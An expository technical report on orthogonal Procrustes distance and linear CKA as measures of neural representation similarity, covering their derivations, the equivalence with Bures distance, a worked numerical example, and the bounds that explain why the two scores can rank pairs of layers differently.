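# Procrustes distance and CKA: how they are related and why their rankings disagree

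## The two measures and the data they compare

Orthogonal Procrustes distance and linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) measure how similar the internal activity is in two neural networks, or in two layers of one network. Researchers use such measures to ask whether networks that start training from different random weights learn the same representations, which layer of one architecture corresponds to which layer of another, and how closely an artificial network resembles a region of a brain. Both measures use nearly the same quantities to produce a single number, but they can rank the same pairs of layers in opposite orders, so a finding that layer A is more like B than like C may depend on which measure the study used.

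A layer is a group of units, or neurons, and each neuron outputs a number, its activation, for every input the network receives. Suppose two layers process the same 1,000 images. Their activations can be matched image by image but not neuron by neuron, because neuron 7 in one layer has no counterpart in the other, and the layers may not even have the same number of neurons. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem by reordering the neurons of a layer. This changes nothing of interest, but subtracting the new table of activations from the old one leaves a large difference. A usable score must therefore stay the same when the neurons are reordered.

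### Activations, Gram matrices and singular values

Both measures compare two layers' activation matrices, X and Y. Each matrix has one row for each of the same M inputs and one column per neuron in its layer. Each row is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, so a layer's response to all the inputs is a cloud of M points. Centring subtracts each column's mean, which moves the middle of the cloud to the origin. From here on, X and Y are centred.

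The Gram matrix K_X = XXᵀ is M by M and holds the inner product between the layer's responses to each pair of inputs. An entry is large and positive when two inputs push the layer away from its average in the same direction, and negative when they push it in opposite directions. Because the rows and columns stand for inputs, K_X and K_Y = YYᵀ have the same size however many neurons the layers have, and matching entries describe the same pair of inputs. The cross-covariance S = XᵀY has a row for each neuron of X and a column for each neuron of Y. Each entry sums the product of two neurons' responses over all inputs, without the division by M − 1 found in a textbook covariance.

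Any matrix S can be factored as UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ is zero off its diagonal. The diagonal entries s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 are the singular values of S. Here each one measures how strongly a direction in X's activation space varies together with a matching direction in Y's. The Frobenius norm ‖S‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, or equivalently of the squared entries of S. The nuclear norm ‖S‖_* is the sum of the singular values. Singular values of 3 and 4 give a Frobenius norm of 5 and a nuclear norm of 7, while singular values of 5 and 0 give 5 for both. So for a fixed Frobenius norm, the nuclear norm is larger when the singular values are spread over more directions. Most of the disagreement between CKA and Procrustes distance comes from this difference between the norms.

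### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing the Gram matrices instead of the neurons. Unroll K_X and K_Y into two long lists of numbers and take the cosine of the angle between them:

CKA = Tr(K_X K_Y) / (‖K_X‖_F ‖K_Y‖_F) = ‖S‖_F² / (‖K_X‖_F ‖K_Y‖_F)

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The two forms agree because multiplying the Gram matrices entry by entry and summing the products gives the sum of the squared entries of S. Comparing the layers over pairs of inputs therefore gives the same result as comparing them over pairs of neurons.

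A third way to write CKA shows which parts of a layer affect it most. The principal components of a layer are the perpendicular directions along which its cloud of points spreads most, in decreasing order of variance. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) writes CKA as a weighted sum over all pairs of components, one from each layer. Each pair contributes the squared overlap between the two components' patterns across the inputs, multiplied by both variances. A normalising constant keeps the total at or below 1. Because of the variance weighting, a component with a hundredth of the top component's variance adds very little to the total.

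This version is called "linear" to distinguish it from versions that replace the inner products in the Gram matrix with a nonlinear kernel. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with linear and nonlinear kernels in most of their experiments and used the linear version by default.

### Procrustes distance and the best rotation

Procrustes distance keeps the clouds of points and turns one of them until it lies as close to the other as possible. The distance is whatever remains:

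d(X, Y) = minimum over Q of ‖X − YQ‖_F, where QᵀQ = I

The condition on Q restricts it to rotations and reflections, which preserve all distances between points in a cloud. If one layer has fewer neurons than the other, we add columns of zeros to its matrix until the two have the same number of columns.

Finding the best Q looks like a hard search, but it has an exact answer, which Peter Schönemann published in 1966. Start by expanding the square. Since Q does not change the size of Y,

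‖X − YQ‖_F² = ‖X‖_F² + ‖Y‖_F² − 2 Tr(SQ)

Only the last term depends on Q, so the task is to make Tr(SQ) as large as possible. Substitute S = UΣVᵀ. A trace stays the same when the factors inside it move round in a cycle, so Tr(UΣVᵀQ) = Tr(ΣZ), with Z = VᵀQU. Because Σ is diagonal, this equals s₁z₁₁ + s₂z₂₂ + …, a sum of singular values weighted by the diagonal entries of Z. Now Z is a product of orthogonal matrices and so is orthogonal itself, and no entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1. The best possible outcome is a 1 in every diagonal position, which means Z = I and Q = VUᵀ. The maximum is then the plain sum of the singular values, and

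d(X, Y)² = ‖X‖_F² + ‖Y‖_F² − 2‖S‖_*

(The lemma in Williams and colleagues prints the best rotation as UVᵀ, but their proof arrives at VUᵀ, which is right for this arrangement of X and Y.)

Ten Berge (1977) credits the solution to five separate publications between 1952 and 1966, the first by Green. Schönemann's version has the advantage of covering matrices of less than full column rank, which any layer with more neurons than there are inputs produces.

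The final nuclear-norm formula no longer contains Q. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) point out in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that it also works for layers of different widths, where it gives the same value as padding the narrower layer with zeros. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) lists Procrustes among the methods that need equal dimensions, which is true of the definition as a search over rotations.

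Kornblith and colleagues note in their appendix that the Frobenius norm of S is also the maximum in a problem of this kind. If W is allowed to be any matrix whose squared entries sum to 1, instead of a rotation Q, the largest attainable Tr(SW) is ‖S‖_F. A rotation has to give every matched pair of directions the same weight, whereas the best W weights each pair in proportion to its singular value.

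### What leaves the scores unchanged

Rotating or reflecting either layer's activation space, which includes reordering its neurons, changes neither measure. Adding a constant to any neuron's output also has no effect, because centring removes it. Multiplying a whole layer by a positive number does not change CKA, and it changes the Procrustes distance only in some versions.

Stretching some directions more than others changes both measures, which Kornblith and colleagues chose deliberately. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older statistical method that was popular for comparing networks at the time, ignores such stretching. One argument for ignoring it is that the next layer's weights can always undo it. Kornblith and colleagues give two main reasons against doing so. They prove that any score unaffected by every invertible linear transformation takes the same value for all full-rank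 layers with at least as many neurons as inputs, so on 500 images it could not tell one full-rank 512-neuron layer from another. They also observe that networks trained from different random weights develop similar large principal components, so the relative sizes of directions carry information that such a score ignores.

*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, includes a stricter score called permutation Procrustes, which allows reordering neurons but not rotating them, so two layers that differ by a rotation count as different. The Procrustes scores in the rest of this report all allow rotations and reflections.

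### Versions of the Procrustes score

Papers use the name "Procrustes" for several different quantities. Dividing each activation matrix by its Frobenius norm before the comparison gives the normalised distance. After the same division, the nuclear norm of S is the Procrustes similarity, a score between 0 and 1. The other scale-free versions are functions of this similarity.

| Score | Formula | Perfect match | No linear relation | Affected by overall scale |
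|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | ‖S‖_F² / (‖K_X‖_F ‖K_Y‖_F) | 1 | 0 | no |
| Procrustes similarity | ‖S‖_* / (‖X‖_F ‖Y‖_F) | 1 | 0 | no |
| Raw Procrustes distance | √(‖X‖_F² + ‖Y‖_F² − 2‖S‖_*) | 0 | √(‖X‖_F² + ‖Y‖_F²) | yes |
| Normalised Procrustes distance | √(2 − 2 × Procrustes similarity) | 0 | √2 | no |
| Squared normalised distance | 2 − 2 × Procrustes similarity | 0 | 2 | no |
| Angular distance | arccos(Procrustes similarity) | 0° | 90° | no |

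Unlike CKA and the normalised distance, the raw Procrustes distance depends on scale. If Y = 2X, so that every activation is doubled, CKA is 1 and the normalised distance is 0, but the raw distance is ‖X‖_F. Suppose ‖X‖_F = 1 and a third layer, also of norm 1, has a Procrustes similarity to X of only 0.6. Its raw distance from X is √0.8, or about 0.89, while the doubled copy's is 1. The raw distance therefore ranks a layer with a different shape as closer to X than a scaled copy of X. A disagreement between CKA and raw Procrustes distance may be due only to scale, so a fair comparison with CKA needs one of the normalised versions.

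Those versions always rank pairs identically, since each is a steadily rising or falling function of Procrustes similarity, but averages over many pairs can still come out in a different order. The versions also differ in whether they satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The normalised distance, the angle and arccos(CKA) satisfy it, but the squared distance and 1 − CKA do not. Williams and colleagues tested for violations using 1 minus Procrustes similarity, which is half the squared distance. They found violations for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions, and for about 10% of 100,000 sampled pairs of image networks compared at their first layer. Violations are a concern when clustering networks, but much less so when only judging which of two pairs is more alike.

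Papers also differ in what they call Procrustes distance. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) uses "orthogonal Procrustes distance" for the squared normalised distance, which runs from 0 to 2, and compares it with 1 − CKA so that high means different for both. Harvey and colleagues use "normalized Procrustes distance" for the raw distance divided by the square root of the number of neurons times the number of inputs. This keeps the value finite as the tables grow, but it does not remove the layers' overall scale. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* describes a scaled Procrustes fit, which combines a rotation with a single stretching factor. The share of variance this fit explains equals the square of Procrustes similarity. Without the stretching factor, the explained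 share has no lower limit. For example, fitting X = 3Y to Y by rotation alone gives −3, even though the two layers have identical shape.

The "no linear relation" column in the table is also a limit that real data seldom reach. With too few inputs, both measures make layers look more alike than they are. Josse and Holmes (2014), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, discuss linear CKA under its older statistical name and give its average value when the rows of one data table are in random order as √(β_X β_Y) / (M − 1), where β is the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions that carry a data table's variance. With 101 inputs and an effective dimension of 50 in each layer, two unrelated layers would average 0.5. Josse and Holmes also describe a simulation in which the coefficient rose only from 0.85 to 0.99 as the correlation between two data tables rose from zero. When Williams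 and colleagues used Procrustes distance to compare convolutional layers, counting every position in the image as a separate neuron, the distance was still increasing at 10,000 images.

### A worked example

An example with four inputs and two neurons is enough to work through both calculations. The responses of layer X to inputs 1 to 4 lie at the corners of a rectangle centred on the origin, 0.894 wide and 0.447 high. Inputs 1 and 2 are on the right, 3 and 4 on the left, 1 and 3 at the top, and 2 and 4 at the bottom. Layer Y puts the same inputs at the same corners of a square with sides of 0.707, also centred on the origin. The same two contrasts between inputs (right against left, top against bottom) are the principal components of both layers, but the variance, meaning the sum of squares along each axis, is split 0.8 and 0.2 in X and 0.5 and 0.5 in Y. It totals 1 in each layer, so both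 Frobenius norms are already 1.

The singular values of S are √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.632 and √(0.2 × 0.5) = 0.316. Their sum, 0.949, is the Procrustes similarity. The squared normalised distance is 2 − 2 × 0.949 = 0.103, the distance is 0.320, and the angle is about 18°. No rotation of the corners improves the fit.

For CKA, the squares of the singular values sum to 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The Gram matrices have Frobenius norms √(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.825 and √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.707, so CKA is 0.5 / (0.825 × 0.707) = 0.857. It is below 1 because every row of K_X contains the values 0.25, 0.15, −0.15 and −0.25 in some order, whereas every row of K_Y contains 0.25, 0, 0 and −0.25. For example, inputs 1 and 2 are somewhat alike in X but unrelated in Y.

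The two scores are on different scales, so the higher Procrustes score, 0.949 against 0.857 for CKA, does not mean that the layers are more similar by that measure. Josse and Holmes note that with a single neuron in each layer, CKA reduces to the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient and Procrustes similarity to its absolute value. A correlation of 0.9 would therefore give a CKA of 0.81 and a Procrustes similarity of 0.9. Only the order in which each measure ranks several pairs can be compared directly.

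A third layer, Z, makes such a comparison possible. It has the same axes but variances of 0.2 and 0.8, so its rectangle is tall where X's is wide. Turning Z by 90° produces X's outline but moves every input to a neighbouring input's corner. Reflecting Z across a 45° line through the origin also produces the outline and puts two inputs where they belong, but it swaps the other two (2 and 3, or 1 and 4, depending on the line), so the layers still do not match. Procrustes similarity between X and Z is 0.8 and CKA is 0.471. By both measures, Y is closer to X than Z is. The squared Procrustes distances also break the triangle inequality, because the distance from X to Z is 0.4, while those from X to Y and from Y to Z add up to only 0.205.

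### Older names for the same scores

Statisticians had both measures decades before anyone applied them to deep networks. Linear CKA is the RV coefficient, which Yves Escoufier introduced in papers of 1970 and 1973 as a generalisation of correlation to groups of variables. Kornblith and colleagues acknowledge this equivalence and trace the formula back to Tucker's congruence coefficient of 1951. Procrustes similarity is the coefficient that Gower gave in 1971 and Lingoes and Schönemann gave in *Alternative measures of fit for the Schönemann-Carroll matrix fitting algorithm* (1974). *Matrix Correlation*, by Ramsay, ten Berge and Styan (1984), discussed such coefficients as a family.

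The two measures then developed mostly separately. Josse and Holmes counted citations and found the RV coefficient in ecology, food science and neuroscience, and the Procrustes coefficient in ecology, neuroscience and the study of biological form. They complain of repeated rediscovery, and note that machine-learning researchers working on kernels had overlooked the RV literature.

Deep learning researchers adopted CKA first. The 2019 paper by Kornblith and colleagues made it a standard tool and discussed Procrustes only in an appendix, which mentions its earlier use for aligning word embeddings across languages. Two years later, Ding and colleagues still called Procrustes distance "classical but often overlooked". The same year, Williams and colleagues, including Kornblith, brought in the angular and raw distances from statistical shape analysis, which studies the shape of a set of landmark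 points regardless of position, rotation and size. By then, Procrustes similarity had also reached machine learning separately under the name normalised Bures similarity, after a distance between matrices that physicists use to distinguish quantum states.

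## Why Procrustes distance equals Bures distance between Gram matrices

Harvey and colleagues proved that Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance between the Gram matrices K_X and K_Y. Procrustes distance is defined by fitting a rotation of the neurons, but the formula for Bures distance has no rotation in it. Procrustes distance can therefore be computed from the two Gram matrices alone, as CKA can.

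The Gram matrix of a centred layer fixes the distance between every pair of points in the cloud, and those distances fix the cloud up to rotation and reflection. Procrustes distance ignores rotations and reflections of either cloud, so it can depend only on the two Gram matrices, and it remains to find the formula.

### Fidelity and Bures distance

A Gram matrix is positive semidefinite, which means that none of its eigenvalues is negative. The nonzero eigenvalues are the layer's variances along its principal components (as sums of squares). Such a matrix K has exactly one positive semidefinite square root, K^½, which keeps the eigenvectors of K and replaces each eigenvalue with its square root. The fidelity of two Gram matrices is

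F(K_X, K_Y) = Tr[(K_X^½ K_Y K_X^½)^½]

If the matrices were single numbers a and b, this would be √(ab). If they share their eigenvectors, it is the sum of √(aᵢbᵢ) over matching eigenvalues. The layered form covers the general case, where the plain product K_X K_Y is not symmetric. Swapping the two matrices leaves F unchanged, although the formula does not look symmetric. The Bures distance B then follows from

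B(K_X, K_Y)² = Tr K_X + Tr K_Y − 2F(K_X, K_Y)

For single numbers the right-hand side is (√a − √b)², so the Bures distance compares square roots.

Both quantities come from quantum theory, where a positive semidefinite matrix of trace 1 describes the state of a system. Two identical states have fidelity 1, and two states that a measurement can always tell apart have fidelity 0. Many physicists use "fidelity" for the square of F. Quantum information theorists usually define the Bures distance as √(1 − F), which is smaller than B by a factor of √2 (Bhatia, Jain and Lim, 2017, *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices*).

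### The proof

The main step is to show that the fidelity equals the nuclear norm of the cross-covariance, F(K_X, K_Y) = ‖S‖_*. The proof uses the fact that PQ and QP have the same nonzero eigenvalues, even when they differ in size. If PQv = λv with λ ≠ 0 and v ≠ 0, then multiplying both sides by Q gives QP(Qv) = λ(Qv), so Qv is an eigenvector of QP with the same eigenvalue. Qv cannot be zero, because then PQv would be zero too. The same argument works in the other direction, so repeated eigenvalues also match.

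1. The singular values of S = XᵀY are the square roots of the eigenvalues of SSᵀ = XᵀYYᵀX = XᵀK_Y X. So ‖S‖_* is the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues of XᵀK_Y X.
2. Split this matrix into Xᵀ times K_Y X and swap the factors. The result is K_Y XXᵀ = K_Y K_X, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues. The matrix now has a row for each input, where before it had a row for each neuron.
3. Split K_Y K_X into K_Y K_X^½ times K_X^½ and swap again. The result is K_X^½ K_Y K_X^½, still with the same nonzero eigenvalues.
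4. This last matrix is positive semidefinite, so the trace of its square root is the sum of the square roots of its eigenvalues. That trace is F by definition, and by step 1 the sum is ‖S‖_*.

The squared Procrustes distance is ‖X‖_F² + ‖Y‖_F² − 2‖S‖_*. The diagonal entries of K_X are the squared lengths of the rows of X, so Tr K_X = ‖X‖_F², and likewise Tr K_Y = ‖Y‖_F². Substituting these traces, and F for ‖S‖_*, gives Tr K_X + Tr K_Y − 2F, which is the squared Bures distance B(K_X, K_Y)².

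In the worked example with the rectangle X and the square Y, the Gram matrices have the same eigenvectors. Their nonzero eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2 for X, and 0.5 and 0.5 for Y. The nonzero eigenvalues of K_X^½ K_Y K_X^½ are therefore 0.4 and 0.1, so F = √0.4 + √0.1 ≈ 0.949. This equals the Procrustes similarity calculated earlier, but the calculation here doesn't involve a rotation.

The same substitution works for the angular distance. Its cosine, the Procrustes similarity, becomes F / √(Tr K_X · Tr K_Y), which is the definition of normalised Bures similarity. *Similarity of Neural Networks with Gradients* (2020) took that score from work on optimal transport and presented it alongside CKA for comparing kernel matrices. *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (2026) measures the effects of data augmentation with the shape angle and relies on this equality to interpret the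 angle as a comparison of Gram matrices.

### Uhlmann's theorem

A theorem that the physicist Armin Uhlmann published in 1976 explains why the two formulas agree better than the proof does. Many activation matrices share the Gram matrix K_X, because XQ has the same Gram matrix as X for every rotation Q. We can measure the overlap of two activation matrices by Tr(XᵀY), the sum of the products of their matching entries. Translated into these terms, Uhlmann's theorem is that the fidelity equals the largest overlap between an activation matrix with Gram matrix K_X and one with Gram matrix K_Y.

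A Gram matrix determines the shape of the cloud but not its orientation, and the fidelity is the largest overlap between the two clouds over all orientations. Finding the orientations that give this overlap is the Procrustes problem. Only the relative orientation matters, so we can hold X fixed and rotate Y alone. Bhatia and colleagues prove the equivalent statement for distances, that B is the smallest Frobenius distance between any two matrices with the given Gram matrices.

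The square root K_X^½ is one of the consistent activation matrices. It describes an imaginary layer with M neurons, one for each input, whose cloud has the same shape as the real one. Without rotation, the overlap between K_X^½ and K_Y^½ is Tr(K_X^½ K_Y^½), which is never more than the fidelity. In the worked example the two are equal because the Gram matrices share their eigenvectors, but in general a further rotation is needed to reach the fidelity. For example, if two one-neuron layers are each scaled to length 1 and have a correlation of 0.9, their square roots overlap by only 0.81, and the best rotation raises this to 0.9.

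### The optimal transport reading

Optimal transport is the problem of moving mass to turn one distribution into another while minimizing the total of mass times squared distance travelled. The 2-Wasserstein distance is the square root of that minimum. It rarely has an explicit formula, but it does for Gaussian distributions. For two Gaussians centred on zero, with covariance matrices K_X and K_Y, it equals the Bures distance between K_X and K_Y.

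Bhatia and colleagues derive this by pairing a random vector x from the first Gaussian with a random vector y from the second. The expected squared distance between them is Tr K_X + Tr K_Y − 2 Tr C, where C is the covariance between x and y. The first two terms are fixed, so the pairing that minimizes the expected squared distance has the largest Tr C. The joint covariance matrix of x and y must be positive semidefinite, which limits C, and the largest Tr C within that limit is the fidelity.

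*Adapted Optimal Transport between Filtered Gaussian Processes* (2026) explains what the Procrustes rotation does in this setting. Let ε be a list of independent standard normal numbers, one per neuron, and let x = Xε. Then x is a random weighted sum of the layer's neurons, with one value for each input, and its covariance is XXᵀ = K_X. For the other layer, let y = YQε, which uses the same random numbers after a rotation Q. Its covariance is K_Y for every rotation Q. The expected squared distance between x and y is ‖X − YQ‖_F². Each Q therefore gives one way to pair the two Gaussians, and the best Procrustes rotation gives the smallest expected squared distance of any pairing.

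Masarotto, Panaretos and Zemel proved the connection between Procrustes distance and optimal transport before neural network researchers noticed it. Their 2018 paper, *Procrustes Metrics on Covariance Operators and Optimal Transportation of Gaussian Processes*, treats random curves, whose covariances are infinite-dimensional. Harvey and colleagues acknowledge the earlier proof and describe their own as straightforward. Their contribution was to apply the result to networks and compare it with CKA.

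### What the identity makes possible

Both Gram matrices are M by M, so the fidelity formula works for layers of different widths without padding or principal component analysis (PCA), which Williams and colleagues offered as another way to bring layers to the same number of dimensions. Unlike padding, PCA changes the distance. Masarotto and colleagues show that the squared distance between a representation and its projection equals the variance that the projection discards. If a layer has total variance 1 and PCA drops 5% of it, the layer moves by √0.05, or about 0.22. Its raw distance to any other layer can change by up to that amount, which could reverse a close comparison. For scale, two unrelated layers of this size are 1.41 apart.

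*Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025) uses the width-free formula because distillation trains a small student network to imitate a larger teacher, and the two usually differ in width.

**The triangle inequality.** Classical shape theory compares clouds in spaces of equal dimension, so it does not directly guarantee the triangle inequality for layers of different widths. The Bures form does, and Bhatia and colleagues give a short proof. They replace the layers X, Y and Z with the square roots of their Gram matrices, which are all M by M. Let U be the rotation that best fits K_Z^½ to K_X^½, and V the one that best fits K_Y^½ to K_Z^½. Applying V and then U to K_Y^½ gives a candidate fit to K_X^½. Its error is at most the distance from X to Z plus the distance from Z to Y, because applying U to both clouds in the second comparison leaves the distance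 between them unchanged. The error of the best fit is no larger, so the distance from X to Y satisfies the same bound.

S has a row or column for every neuron, while the fidelity needs only M-by-M matrices, so the Gram form takes less computation when there are many more neurons than inputs. For 500 images and two convolutional layers with 100,000 activations each, it replaces a 100,000-by-100,000 problem with a 500-by-500 one. With many inputs and few neurons, the nuclear-norm form takes less computation.

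A neuroscientist may record a few hundred cells from a region that contains millions, and want to know what the distance would be with all of them. A rotation of infinitely many neurons is hard to picture, but K_X divided by the number of neurons converges as the number of neurons grows. Similarly, S divided by the number of inputs converges as the number of inputs grows. Because the two forms of the distance are equal, Harvey and colleagues could use whichever form keeps its matrices finite in size to show that a suitably scaled distance converges in either case.

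*Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) also uses the Gram form to prove that the squared Procrustes distance has no unbiased estimator based on such recordings, meaning no formula that gives the right answer on average whatever the true value. Suppose every neuron in region X responds to the inputs with the same pattern, and a fraction p of the neurons in region Y share this pattern while the rest have an unrelated one. With all neurons included, the fidelity is √p and the squared distance is 2 − 2√p. In a recording of N neurons from Y, only the number that share X's pattern carries information about p. That number follows a binomial distribution, so the average of any estimate is a polynomial in p. Since √p is not a polynomial, the average cannot match the true squared distance across any range of p. CKA has the same problem, because in this example it equals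 p / √(2p² − 2p + 1), which is not a polynomial either. Corrections can reduce the bias of both measures but cannot remove it.

### Euclidean and Bures geometry

With both measures written in terms of Gram matrices, Harvey and colleagues could put them in matching forms:

CKA = 1 − ½ ‖K_X / ‖K_X‖_F − K_Y / ‖K_Y‖_F‖_F²

Procrustes similarity = 1 − ½ B(K_X / Tr K_X, K_Y / Tr K_Y)²

CKA scales each Gram matrix to Frobenius norm 1 and takes the ordinary Euclidean distance, entry by entry. Procrustes similarity scales each one to trace 1 and takes the Bures distance. (The formula in Harvey and colleagues prints Tr K_Y under both matrices, which is a slip.)

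Suppose the two Gram matrices share their eigenvectors and both have trace 1, so that each eigenvalue is a component's share of the variance. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the matching eigenvalues, the squared Euclidean distance is the sum of (aᵢ − bᵢ)², and the squared Bures distance is the sum of (√aᵢ − √bᵢ)². Now suppose one component has a share of 0.51 in one layer and 0.50 in the other, and a second has 0.01 in one and is missing from the other. Each component contributes 0.0001 to the squared Euclidean distance. The large component contributes about 0.00005 to the squared Bures distance and the small one contributes 0.01, roughly 200 times as much. Bures distance is therefore far more sensitive than Euclidean distance to the loss of a weak component. CKA scales the matrices differently, but it still multiplies each by a single number, so weak components gain no weight relative to strong ones.

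One argument for Bures geometry is that it keeps variances from becoming negative. In Euclidean geometry, the path between two Gram matrices is a straight line, and extending it can produce a matrix that no layer could have. In the worked example, going from Y's variances (0.5, 0.5) to X's (0.8, 0.2) and then the same distance again gives (1.1, −0.1). The Bures path moves the aligned activations instead, and the same extension gives about (1.17, 0.04), which a layer could have. Harvey and colleagues mention this problem in connection with studies that optimise CKA by gradient descent. It matters less for scoring two existing layers, since Gram matrices computed from real activations never have negative variances.

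For a fixed set of inputs, a sequence of Gram matrices that approaches a target in Bures distance also approaches it in Euclidean (Frobenius) distance, and vice versa. This can fail as the number of inputs grows. Masarotto and colleagues give the example of a matrix with n eigenvalues of 1/n each. As n increases, its Frobenius norm, 1/√n, shrinks towards zero, but its trace stays at 1, and so does its Bures distance from the zero matrix. So when variance is spread thinly over many directions, the Euclidean distance can be close to zero even though the Bures distance is not.

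Euclidean distance between Gram matrices has practical advantages. Xiong and colleagues study a version divided by the numbers of neurons and inputs but not scaled to a fixed norm. Its square has an unbiased estimator, and networks can be placed as points in Euclidean space with the distances between them preserved exactly. Procrustes distance allows only an approximate map, though the map can be accurate. When Williams and colleagues mapped the shape angles between mouse brain regions into enough dimensions, 95% of the distances were off by at most about 5%. The drawback of the unscaled Euclidean distance is that it changes when a layer's activations are all multiplied by a constant.

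Harvey and colleagues explicitly decline to call Bures geometry inherently superior, and advise judging case by case whether the Euclidean version is good enough. Xiong and colleagues, who include Harvey and Williams, recommend using several measures together and don't claim that their Euclidean distance is superior.

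## How tightly CKA and Procrustes similarity bound each other

The CKA of two layers limits the values their Procrustes similarity can take, and vice versa. The width of that range depends on how many dimensions the layers use and how many they differ in. For layers with hundreds of dimensions, the range can be so wide that one score is a poor guide to the other.

To compare the two measures fairly, we use CKA and P², where P is Procrustes similarity, because CKA equals P² when each layer has a single neuron.

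### The rank envelope

Squaring P puts the two scores in the same form:

P² = ‖S‖_*² / (‖K_X‖_* ‖K_Y‖_*)

CKA = ‖S‖_F² / (‖K_X‖_F ‖K_Y‖_F)

The nuclear norm of a Gram matrix is the sum of its eigenvalues, which is its trace, so the first line is the earlier definition squared. The formulas differ only in the norm. Harvey and colleagues (2023) use this to bound each score by the other.

The rank r of a matrix A is the number of its nonzero singular values, and the two norms of A satisfy

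‖A‖_F ≤ ‖A‖_* ≤ √r ‖A‖_F

The left inequality holds because squaring a sum of positive numbers gives the sum of their squares plus positive cross terms. The right one follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that the average of r numbers is never more than their root mean square.

Let r_X and r_Y be the ranks of K_X and K_Y. For a lower bound on P², replace the numerator ‖S‖_*² with the smaller ‖S‖_F², and each trace in the denominator with the larger √r ‖K‖_F. For an upper bound, replace each trace with the smaller ‖K‖_F, and ‖S‖_*² with the larger min(r_X, r_Y) ‖S‖_F². That last step is valid because S = XᵀY cannot have a higher rank than either layer. The result is

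CKA / √(r_X r_Y) ≤ P² ≤ min(r_X, r_Y) × CKA

This envelope is very loose for wide layers. A layer of BERT-base, a language model, has 768 neurons, so its rank can reach 768. If two layers of that rank have a CKA of 0.99, the envelope guarantees only that P² is at least 0.99/768, which makes P at least 0.036. The upper bound on P² is 760, which has no effect because P never exceeds 1. At this rank, the upper bound restricts P only when CKA is below 1/768, or about 0.0013.

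Some pairs of layers reach the ends of the envelope, but their scores are low. A pair reaches the lower end when each layer has r components of equal variance and the two layers share exactly one component. P and CKA are then both 1/r, so P² = CKA/r.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026), which is about when networks that solve the same task must develop matching neurons, contains an example close to the upper end. It uses two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance. One layer contains n copies of the first neuron and one copy of the second, and the other layer contains one copy of the first and n copies of the second. CKA is then 2n/(n² + 1), which falls towards zero as n grows, even though a linear map can compute either layer from the other. P is 2√n/(n + 1), which also falls, but more slowly. With n = 100, CKA is 0.020 and P is 0.198, so P² is 1.96 times CKA, close to the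 limit of 2 for layers of rank 2.

Statisticians had a similar bound three decades earlier. Josse and Holmes credit it to Lazraq, Cléroux and Kiers (1992), in *Mesures de liaison vectorielle et généralisation de l'analyse canonique*. For tables with p and q columns, the review prints it as

√(pq) × P² ≤ CKA ≤ P² / √(pq)

This inequality cannot be right, because two identical two-column tables have P = CKA = 1 and √(pq) = 2, which would require 2 ≤ 1 ≤ ½. The factors look swapped. With 1/√(pq) on the left and √(pq) on the right, the inequality is true and follows from the envelope above, since a table's rank is at most its number of columns and the smaller of two ranks is at most their geometric mean.

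### The exact identity

The envelope is loose because it replaces each ratio of norms with its most extreme possible value. Keeping the actual ratios gives an equation. The effective dimension of a matrix A is

R(A) = ‖A‖_*² / ‖A‖_F²

The norm inequalities imply that R(A) lies between 1 and the rank of A. It is 1 when A has a single nonzero singular value, and it equals the rank when all nonzero singular values are equal. Between these extremes, R(A) depends mostly on the large singular values. Suppose a layer has one component with half the variance and 500 more that share the other half equally. Its Gram matrix has rank 501, but its effective dimension is only about 4.

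Now substitute ‖S‖_*² = R(S) ‖S‖_F² into the formula for P², and ‖K‖_* = √R(K) ‖K‖_F for each Gram matrix. The Frobenius norms that remain are those in CKA, so

P² = CKA × R(S) / √(R(K_X) R(K_Y))

R(S) measures how many pairs of matching directions the covariation between the layers is spread over. It raises P² relative to CKA because spreading the covariation over more directions increases the nuclear norm relative to the Frobenius norm. The denominator, the geometric mean of the two layers' effective dimensions, lowers P² relative to CKA because a layer with its variance spread over many directions has a large trace relative to its Frobenius norm. So P² is greater than CKA when the layers' covariation is spread over more directions than their variance is, and less than CKA when it is spread over fewer.

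Both cases are easy to produce. For the rectangle X and the square Y in the worked example, the singular values of S are 0.632 and 0.316, so R(S) = 1.8. The effective dimensions of the layers are 1.47 and 2, with a geometric mean of 1.715. Multiplying the CKA of 0.857 by 1.8/1.715 gives 0.9, which is the square of the Procrustes similarity, 0.949.

The opposite case occurs when the layer with 501 components is compared with a copy that keeps only the strongest one. S has a single nonzero singular value, so R(S) = 1. The copy also has effective dimension 1, and the denominator is √4, or 2. CKA is 0.999 and P² is half of that, so P is about 0.71. Removing half of the layer's variance barely affects CKA because each lost component had at most 0.1% of the variance.

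The identity explains a gap between the scores, but we cannot use it to predict P from CKA, because computing R(S) requires the sum of the singular values of S, which is enough to compute P directly.

Harvey and colleagues ran a simulation to show how loosely the scores are related. They drew pairs of random 10-by-10 matrices from Wishart distributions and used them as the square roots of Gram matrices. A Wishart matrix is a sum of outer products of random Gaussian vectors, and its degrees of freedom are the number of outer products in the sum. In one set of pairs, the two matrices were independent, with 1 and 5 degrees of freedom. In the other set, the second matrix was the first plus a draw with 4 degrees of freedom. Plotting P against CKA gave a scatter of points inside the envelope instead of a single curve. They conclude that the two scores can differ by a factor of two or three and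 that researchers should not expect them to behave alike in practice.

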